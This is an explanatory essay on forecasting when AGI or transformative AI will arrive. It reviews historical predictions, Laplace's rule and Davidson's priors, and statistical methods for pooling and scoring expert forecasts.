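The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists these and many more. But several look less foolish in context. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, checked the original texts and found that people often exaggerate the early hype. People usually date Simon's sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. It comes from a discussion of future jobs, in which Simon expected people to keep their advantage in work that requires adapting flexibly to rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

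Minsky denied making the 1970 prediction. The journalist who reported it also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Good's forecasts included more doubt than people remember. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which Good thought only more likely than not. Good could therefore have put almost half the probability on dates after 2059.

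Some of the optimism was real, though. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good's best guess for an explosion of machine intelligence was 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994.

The wider field was more cautious than its most famous members. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists on when machines would reach adult human intelligence, about 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. Machines had not reached that level by 2022, as the largest group predicted.

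The field also did not keep repeating the same mistake. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow areas such as configuring computer orders. A search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992.

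The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the best early sceptics, criticised the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser judges the criticism largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus looked closely at what the programs could and couldn't do, rather than relying on the field's record, which was still short. A sceptic who did the same today would be examining very different programs.

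### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. About a third of those 95 predicted AI in 16 to 25 years. That is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that no one will soon be embarrassed by a failed prediction. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

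Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error. Armstrong then compared the predictions again, using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters.

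| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The cluster is clearest among people who worked on AGI. Other AI researchers were almost as likely to name a date more than 75 years away as one in the cluster. The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little.

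AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things from the same database, which left 65 predictions. The number of years between a prediction and its predicted date barely changed over the decades, and its correlation with the year of the prediction was only 0.13. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all fell below the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

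The collection also overstates how optimistic people were. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people with exciting forecasts are more eager to announce them. Muehlhauser notes that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

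AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that some reasonable forecasts stay 20 years ahead for decades, so this pattern does not prove that forecasters are ignoring the evidence. If AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived, the median date is always about 23 years away. A forecaster who believed this in 1990 and still believed it in 2010 would have moved the median date 20 years later without making any error.

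Many current forecasts don't fit the joke anyway. In November 2026 the Metaculus median for AGI was less than four years away.

### Why failures so far can only be in one direction

Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and concluded that recent predictions probably had the same biases. AI Impacts objected that the failed predictions are a skewed sample, because predictions with short timelines fail first.

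Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. By 2012, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, as have two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of those six failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were for ten years. Anyone who studied only the failures would think people had expected AI sooner than they really did.

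A similar problem affects the whole argument from past failures, because until AGI arrives, a prediction can fail only by being too early. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2090 cannot yet be proved wrong. If AGI arrives in 2031, every prediction of 2060 or 2090 will join the list of failures. The present list would contain only predictions that were too early even if forecasters had tended to predict dates that were too late.

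### Turning seventy failed years into a number

The failures still carry some information, because each year without AGI makes it a little more likely that AGI is hard. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to measure this while considering how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begin by considering every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these chances over the next m years cancels most of the terms and leaves

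P(no success in the next m years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so the end of 2026 marks 70 years without AGI. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2050, 24 years later, is 71/95, or 75%. The chance of none by the end of 2100 is 71/145, or 49%. By the same rule, a treatment for a brain disease due in 2055 has a 71% chance of arriving before AGI, nearly four times the figure in the first section's invented forecast.

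These large tails come from a single fact. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains what is wrong with this calculation. Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, or 99% within ten years if the trials were months instead of years. Those probabilities are too high for a very ambitious project that had just begun.

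In Davidson's alternative, a forecaster decides when serious research began, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower that estimate. To estimate the chance of success in the first year, Davidson looked at comparable projects. In a list of 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientists eventually achieved, for example, the median took 75 years. Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

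If the first-year chance is 1/N and the estimate falls at the same kind of rate as in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes

P(no success in the next m years) = (N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The results at the end of 2026, with n equal to 70, are as follows.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of no AGI by 2050 | Chance of no AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
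| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 75% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 88% | 70% |
| 1 in 300 | 94% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 94% |

Correcting the early optimism of Laplace's rule makes the tail fatter, but most of the tail comes from the initial assumption that AGI would probably take centuries. The failures add little, since with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, seventy failed years lower the annual chance only to 1 in 370. Davidson similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving soon.

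The tail also depends on what counts as a trial. A year of research in 1965 involved a few people and very weak computers, so it seems odd to give it the same weight as 2026. Measuring trials by research labour or computing power, which have both grown quickly, puts many more of them in recent and future years. Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research labour and 15% when counting compute.

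Davidson combined these methods, giving 10% of the initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave 5% to 35% by 2100. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* gives Davidson's central estimate for 2060 as 13%. Together, these central estimates imply a chance of about 89% that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never.

### What the calculation leaves out

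Davidson compares this exercise to going into isolation in 1956 and receiving a short report each year. Each report would cover the amount of research and computing power devoted to AI and whether AGI existed yet, but not what the latest systems could do.

In 2021 this omission probably made the near-term estimates too high. Davidson wrote that the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI, which should lower anyone's estimate for the next few years. Now it makes the estimates too low. A person coming out of isolation in December 2026 would learn that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and would surely expect AGI sooner.

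Bayes' rule shows how much sooner today's AI should lead us to expect AGI. We divide the prior odds that AGI arrives after 2050 or never by a factor, which is how many times more likely today's AI would be if AGI arrives by 2050 than if it doesn't. The factors below are invented.

| Starting point | Before looking at today's AI | 10 times more likely | 30 times more likely | 100 times more likely |
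|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 75% | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| Davidson's combined estimate | 89% | 45% | 21% | 7% |
| Davidson's formula, 1 in 300 | 94% | 61% | 34% | 13% |

People will disagree about the factor. Suppose there was a 30% chance that AI would be this capable by 2026 in worlds where AGI arrives by 2050. If the chance was 3% in the other worlds, the factor is 10, and if it was 1%, the factor is 30. Somebody who thinks today's systems still lack something essential will choose a smaller factor.

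The starting point still matters. With a factor of 10, Davidson's combined estimate leaves a tail about twice as large as Laplace's rule does. So a forecaster who thinks AGI was always likely to be extremely hard can reasonably keep a thick tail today. But the thickness comes mostly from that view and a judgment about current AI, and only slightly from the number of failed years.

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, similarly listed Davidson's work among arguments about the burden of proof, separately from the actual forecasts. He gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100, compared with Davidson's 20% for AGI.

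### Forecasts that were too late

The median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By November 2026, about 28 years earlier, AI had helped solve two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

Other forecasters expected such a result sooner, but most still did not expect it this soon. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with a 7% chance of a date after 2069. That question is harder to satisfy because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put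 the chance at about 30% or less, leaving at least about 70% for later dates or never.

The old way of thinking about hard problems also did badly here. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to show why nobody can predict insights, and thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close. Riemann proposed it in 1859, so by the end of 2025 it had gone 166 years without a proof. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 168 chance (0.6%) that someone would prove it in 2026.

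This example is not a fair test of the rule, because it uses a famous problem chosen after it was solved. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, remains open. But the example shows how a long run of failures can become a poor guide when people get a new tool.

Todd compared forecasts with outcomes across a wider range of measures in October 2026. His own formal forecasts predicted faster progress than those of most experts and superforecasters, but two of them still greatly underestimated it.

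| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
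| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |

Todd had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

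Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts of AI progress being too slow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in a couple of years. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

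The aggressive forecasts did comparatively well. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Williams notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has also held up surprisingly well.

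### Should forecasters now correct the other way?

The direction of the errors has not been stable, which is a reason not to replace one rule of thumb with another, such as subtracting ten years from every forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Then language models improved so quickly in 2022 and 2023 that they surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Moving every date later in response to the earlier errors would have made the next set of forecasts worse.

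Forecast errors also differ by task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares older forecasts of AI milestones with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, but it missed the forecast dates for beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* (2020) and folding laundry as well as the best humans (2021).

Old forecasts are also hard to learn from in general. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that they were often too vague to judge. The recent forecasts are precise, but almost all of those that can be scored were made less than five years ahead. The misses also share a single cause, as in the 2022 tournament, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten independent mistakes.

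A forecaster should therefore count the recent surprises only once. By the same logic, someone who expects AGI in 2033 after studying current systems has no good reason to add twenty years to that forecast because Simon's 1960 prediction was wrong.

### Do these misses tell us when the economy will change?

Forecasts that AI would have little economic effect by now have been right, but their success is almost no evidence about whether transformative AI will come early or late, because people who expect it in 2032 and people who expect it in 2080 mostly agreed that GDP would look normal in 2026.

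The companies' annual revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world economy. If it tripled every year from July 2026, it would reach about 1% in mid-2028 and about 8% by mid-2030. So even extremely fast growth would barely show up in this year's GDP figures, though it would be very hard to miss four years later.

The surprises in mathematics are better evidence about when AI will be capable than about when it will change the economy. Suppose an economist expects AGI in 2045 and a transformed economy 25 years later, in 2070. If recent progress moves the economist's AGI date to 2032 but the delay stays the same, the transformation moves to 2057, which is 13 years earlier but still in the right tail. The tail would shrink much more if the economist also decided that capable AI would speed up its own adoption, but mathematical proofs provide little evidence about whether it would.

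Some early AI researchers thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but neither human-level AI nor an economic transformation followed. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether skill at mathematics will also turn out to be weak evidence that they are near.

But the comparison is weaker than it looks. The 1997 machine could only play chess, whereas the language models that prove theorems can also write software and answer medical questions, and customers already pay for that work. GDP figures for 2028 to 2030 will be a much better test than any evidence so far.

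## How does combining forecasts fatten or thin the tail?

A group's combined forecast depends on both the individual forecasts and the formula used to combine them. If three forecasters give late arrival a 5%, 20% and 60% chance, common formulas produce estimates from 20% to 35%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, switching from the mean to the median raises the chance of arrival after mid-century by roughly 15 percentage points and lowers the chance of arrival after 2100 by about as much. Averaging the probabilities makes most sense when forecasters hold rival views of how the world works, as AI forecasters often do.

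### Four ways to combine three forecasts

The three forecasters, Anna (5%), Ben (20%) and Clara (60%), are invented. Anna's figure is close to the rough estimate for AI safety leaders, and Clara's matches the LEAP experts'.

The linear pool averages their probabilities. If Sᵢ(t) is forecaster i's chance that AI has not arrived by year t, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, then

S(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t) + … + wₙSₙ(t)

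With equal weights, the linear pool gives 28%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains that weather forecasters can do better than equal weights by estimating the weights from past forecasts and outcomes. Nobody has such a record for the arrival of AGI, so AGI forecasters can't estimate weights this way.

The logarithmic pool uses odds instead, where O = S / (1 − S). For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, it takes the geometric mean of the odds:

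O(t) = [O₁(t) × O₂(t) × … × Oₙ(t)]^(1/n)

Anna's odds of late arrival are 0.053, Ben's are 0.25 and Clara's are 1.5. Their geometric mean is 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 21%.

The median is simply the middle answer, 20%. It would stay at 20% if Clara said 99%.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%. If Anna lowers her figure from 5% to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only from 28% to 27%, but the geometric mean falls from 21% to 7%. If Anna says 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others think. This sensitivity is reasonable if Anna has excellent evidence but a serious flaw if she is overconfident.

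The linear pool gives a thicker tail than the geometric mean or the median when most forecasters think late arrival is unlikely, and a thinner one when most think it is likely. Suppose three other forecasters, asked about a harder milestone, give late arrival a 40%, 80% and 95% chance. The linear pool is now 72%, the geometric mean 79% and the median 80%. In both examples the linear pool is closest to 50%, because the forecaster who disagrees with the other two affects it more than the other methods.

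### Averaging the years

The fourth method, quantile averaging, takes the year by which each person gives arrival a certain probability, and averages those years. If tᵢ(p) is the year by which forecaster i thinks arrival has probability p, the pooled year is

t(p) = [t₁(p) + t₂(p) + … + tₙ(p)] / n

This requires more than each forecaster's figure for 2050, so suppose the three give these dates. Clara also gives a 15% chance that AI never arrives.

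| Chance of arrival by this year | Anna | Ben | Clara | Average year | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2030 | 2033 | 2050 | 2038 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2031 | 2035 | 2060 | 2042 | 2035 |
| 65% | 2034 | 2041 | 2075 | 2050 | 2041 |
| 80% | 2038 | 2050 | 2120 | 2069 | 2050 |
| 90% | 2044 | 2067 | Never | None | 2067 |

The average year is 2050 in the 65% row, which leaves a 35% chance of arrival after 2050, the highest of the four methods. Clara's much later dates raise the average. The median year is 2050 in the 80% row, which leaves 20%, the same as the median of the probabilities.

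The method fails in the last row because 2044, 2067 and "never" have no meaningful average. If "never" counts as infinitely far away, the average is infinite there and at every other percentile above Clara's 85th. The pooled forecast then gives "never" a 15% chance even if Anna and Ben are certain that AI will arrive, whereas the linear pool would give it 5%. Replacing "never" with a very late year doesn't help, because the average in the last row then depends heavily on the year chosen. It is 2370 with the year 3000 and 4704 with the year 10,000.

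### Why an average of good forecasts is too spread out

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, such as 20% of the time for events given a 20% chance. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a linear pool (a weighted average) of calibrated forecasts is too spread out to be calibrated, unless the forecasts are always identical.

Their proof uses the forecast probability of arrival by the date the event actually happened. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The linear pool's value for each question is the average of the forecasters' values. Averaging values that aren't perfectly correlated reduces their variance, so the pool's values cluster towards the middle. Outcomes therefore fall in the pool's early and late tails less often than the pool implies.

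The extra spread comes from disagreement. For a linear pool,

variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) combines two bell-shaped forecasts of disease cases in two ways. One forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The linear pool has a standard deviation of about 12.7, larger than that of either forecast. Quantile averaging gives a single bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5.

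*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this pattern is general. Quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool but always has a lower variance. However, a lower variance doesn't guarantee a thinner tail after a particular date. In the table above, quantile averaging leaves 35% after 2050 and the linear pool leaves 28%. The comparison also holds only if the means and variances are finite, and they aren't if any forecaster gives "never" a positive probability.

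Even quantile averaging can produce a distribution that is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three interchangeable forecasters, in which the expected squared error of their average prediction is 2.83. A calibrated pool would also have an expected variance of 2.83, but quantile averaging gives 3.5 and the linear pool about 4.2.

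These results assume that each forecaster has the right amount of doubt. Real forecasters often have too little, so the results don't justify trimming the right tail of every pooled AI forecast. When forecasters are overconfident, the linear pool's extra spread corrects for it, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain the pool's success in practice. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested quantile averaging on 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged forecasts were accurate.

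AI forecasters have probably been overconfident too. AI's results in mathematics surprised both groups in the 2022 tournament, and the speed-up in November 2026 surprised the AI Futures Project. These surprises are a good reason to keep some extra spread in a pooled forecast, but they are weaker support for a thick right tail, because in both cases AI improved faster than the forecasters expected.

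### Should anyone push the pooled figure further?

Some statisticians recommend "extremizing", which moves a pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. If d is 1.5, Anna, Ben and Clara's geometric mean falls from 21% to 12%.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) explains the reasoning with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two people each see a different flip, and both flips come up heads. Each should give the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads, so their average is also two-thirds. But someone who had seen both flips would say three-quarters. The average is too cautious because it reflects the evidence from only one flip.

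According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), extremizing has improved pooled forecasts in practice, and the right amount is larger when the forecasters' information overlaps less. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose considered view is 2% can therefore err upwards by much more than downwards, so random mistakes push the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

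It is hard to know which way to adjust a pooled AI forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that the forecast should move away from the base rate, which is only sometimes 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the figure should go up, and moving it towards zero would make it less accurate.

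If O is the odds of late arrival in the combined forecast and O_b is the base-rate odds, the adjusted odds are O_b × (O / O_b)^d. With d at 1.5, a combined forecast of 21% rises if the base rate is below 21% and falls if it is above. There is no agreed base rate for late arrival, so the adjustment could fatten or thin the tail.

| Assumed starting point for late arrival | Pooled 21% after extremizing |
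|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 75%, from Laplace's rule | 7.5% |

Under the assumptions of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), moving a combined forecast modestly away from 50%, known as extremizing, is more likely to help than to hurt, though it isn't guaranteed to. Those assumptions fit AI timelines badly because most forecasters have read the same METR estimates and benchmark results, and many have read one another's forecasts. Anna and Clara mostly disagree about what the shared evidence means, so extremizing their forecasts would count the same evidence twice. A planner therefore has little reason to extremize a forecast of late arrival.

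### The curves behind the AI Impacts survey

Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gives only three points on a timeline, so each response needs a fitted curve before pooling. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve, a standard formula for waiting times, to each of 1,714 responses about HLMI and averaged the curves, which is a linear pool with equal weights.

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski re-analysed the data for AI Impacts and tested how much each step mattered. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. The fit was extremely poor in about the worst 15% of cases. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from 10% to 0.02%.

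Such errors seem to have had little effect on the combined forecast, which hardly changed when Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass through every point. Other standard formulas, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but Adamczewski doesn't fully understand the result. The choice of curve matters much more for a funder who relies on one person's forecast than for one who relies on thousands.

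The choice of pooling method greatly affects the result. Adamczewski's preferred version takes the median of the curves and gives the questions about HLMI and full automation equal weight. The left-hand column below estimates the mean with the same weighting, using the original published curves.

| | Mean of the curves | Median of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no arrival by 2048 | About 65% | 80% |
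| Chance of no arrival by 2103 | About 36% | 20% |

Using the median instead of the mean thickens the tail after mid-century and thins it after 2100. Most responses give arrival by 2048 a low probability, but an optimistic minority raises the mean. In most responses arrival by 2103 is likely, but a sceptical minority lowers the mean. That minority strongly affects the far end of the original forecast for full automation, which doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

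The respondents' raw answers show the same effect without any fitted curves. Those asked for the probability of full automation within 50 years gave a mean of 25% but a median of only 10%, so the chance of a later date, or none, is 75% using the mean and 90% using the median. For HLMI within 40 years, the mean and median are much closer, at 55% and 50%.

The geometric mean of the odds can't be used to pool these answers because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. Averaging the years doesn't work either. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for full automation to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

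The median can also change sharply when a few forecasters change their minds. Forecasts of full automation by 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Suppose that 55 of 100 forecasters give late arrival a 5% chance and 45 give it 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 43%. If six people switch from 5% to 90%, the median jumps to 90%, while the mean rises only to 48%. A funder wouldn't want six people's opinions to make that much difference.

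Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether applied to probabilities or to years. So the survey supports a probability of about 65% to 80% for arrival after mid-century when the two questions count equally, and 20% to 36% for arrival after about 2100.

### Rival views or noisy readings?

Howerton and colleagues suggest choosing a pooling method by asking why the forecasts differ. If each forecast describes a different way the world might work, the differences are real uncertainty, and the linear pool keeps them. If the forecasts all estimate the same thing with random error, the differences are noise, and quantile averaging removes them.

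They tested this with simulated epidemics. In one version, two models assumed that immunity fades and two assumed that it lasts. Most simulated epidemics ended with either 500 to 1,000 total cases or 1,500 to 2,000, but quantile averaging placed one of its peaks between those ranges. The linear pool did better for 84% of the simulated outcomes. The result changed when they predicted the largest number of cases in a single week, which barely depends on whether immunity fades. When the models' estimates of how fast the disease spreads were scattered around the true value, quantile averaging did better 71% of the time.

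AI timelines look more like the dispute over immunity. One forecaster may think AI will soon automate its own development, while another thinks governments will stop it or factories and hospitals will take decades to adopt it. If the first expects transformation in 2030 and the second in 2080, averaging the years gives 2055, a date neither has any particular reason to expect.

Ord thinks lasting disagreement calls for a broad forecast. In the Forethought essay, he suggests making one by mixing the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who in 2023 forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, which is some evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise.

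If exactly one of Anna, Ben and Clara has the right view, and each is equally likely to be that person, then by the law of total probability the chance of late arrival equals the linear pool's 28%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar argument about someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. It recommends averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, rather than taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3%.

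Some of the spread in AI forecasts is still noise or comes from the questions. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability within 20 years gave 30%. Both groups had the same definition of HLMI, so the question format probably explains most of the difference. Mixing forecasts of different milestones, such as AGI and a transformed economy, also adds false disagreement.

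One solution is to remove the noise within each view before combining the views, since Howerton and colleagues note that groups of similar forecasts may need different treatment from the full set. Suppose five people who expect AI to automate its own research give late arrival a 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 13% chance, and two who expect slow adoption give it 55% and 65%. The group medians are 5% and 60%, which average to 32.5%, while averaging all seven forecasts gives 21%. The seven-person average favours whichever view is more common among those asked. Weighting the views equally avoids this but can give a weak theory as much influence as a strong one, so a planner still has to judge how plausible each view is.

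A mixture can also count the same view twice. Ord's forecast already allows for the possibility that Kokotajlo or Erdil is right, so a mixture of all three gives extra weight to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views. The same happens when any forecaster has moved towards a colleague's opinion, unless the colleague has moved just as far in return.

The weights should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all agree that a new result is twice as likely if AI arrives by 2050 as if it arrives later. Their chances of later arrival fall to about 3%, 11% and 43%, which average 19%. But Clara's view should also lose weight, because it made the result less likely than Anna's did. Bayes' rule gives Anna's view 38% of the weight, Ben's 35% and Clara's 27%, which lowers the pooled chance to 16.5%. A planner who updates the forecasts but leaves the weights equal will stay at 19%, which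 makes the tail too thick.

It also helps to know which forecaster contributes most of the tail. In the original mixture, Clara's view supplies about 70% of the probability of late arrival. The value of a slow project therefore depends heavily on whether Clara expects, say, a ban or a catastrophe, even though the pooled probability of late arrival is 28% in either case.

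## Can forecasts that resolve decades from now be scored or rewarded?

Organisers can score a forecast about 2060 in 2060, but a score that distant gives forecasters little reason to be careful today. Cash rewards can also distort AI forecasts, because money may be worth much less once AI has transformed the economy. Under several proposals, organisers would reward forecasters sooner, for predicting other people's opinions. In one experiment, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions about the following month, but nobody knows whether it works for dates decades away.

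### How a proper scoring rule works

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score, a common choice, is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

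Suppose a sponsor asks for the probability that the world will reach the end of 2060 without transformative AI, and promises to pay each forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% can expect these payments.

| Stated chance of no arrival | Payment if AI hasn't arrived | Payment if it has | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $97.50 | $997.50 | $817.50 |
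| 20% | $360 | $960 | $840 |
| 40% | $640 | $840 | $800 |

The honest answer earns $22.50 more than a careless answer of 5%. But at 5% interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2060 is worth only 19 cents today, so the $22.50 is worth about $4.30, which is too little to get anyone to spend a week studying AI.

Delaying payment doesn't by itself favour early or late dates. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper when every payment is multiplied by the same constant, so 20% is still the best answer. A sponsor could cancel the discount by investing the prize until 2060. The forecaster would still have to trust the sponsor to pay, and a 50-year-old would have to live to 84 to collect it.

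### When AI changes the value of the prize

The bias arises when payments are worth more under one outcome than the other. Lehmann gives the example of an employee asked to estimate the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm can pay only when it survives, the employee does best by answering zero, whatever the real risk.

AI creates a similar problem. If p is the forecaster's real probability of no arrival, a is the value of a dollar in that case, and b is its value if AI has arrived, the most profitable answer under the Brier score is

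f = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If p is 20% and a and b are equal, the forecaster should answer 20%. If a dollar is worth only a quarter as much after AI arrives, the best answer is 50%. If it is worth nothing, because everyone is dead or already has everything they want, the best answer is 100%. The incentive therefore usually fattens the right tail. But somebody who expects AI to take their job might value a dollar twice as much afterwards, in which case they should answer 11%.

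Betting markets have this problem too, and traders also lose the interest they could have earned elsewhere. In a hypothetical market on whether transformative AI arrives by the end of 2050, a "yes" share pays $1 on arrival, a "no" share pays $1 at the end of 2050 if it hasn't arrived, and the two together cost $1. People read the price of "no" as the chance of late arrival.

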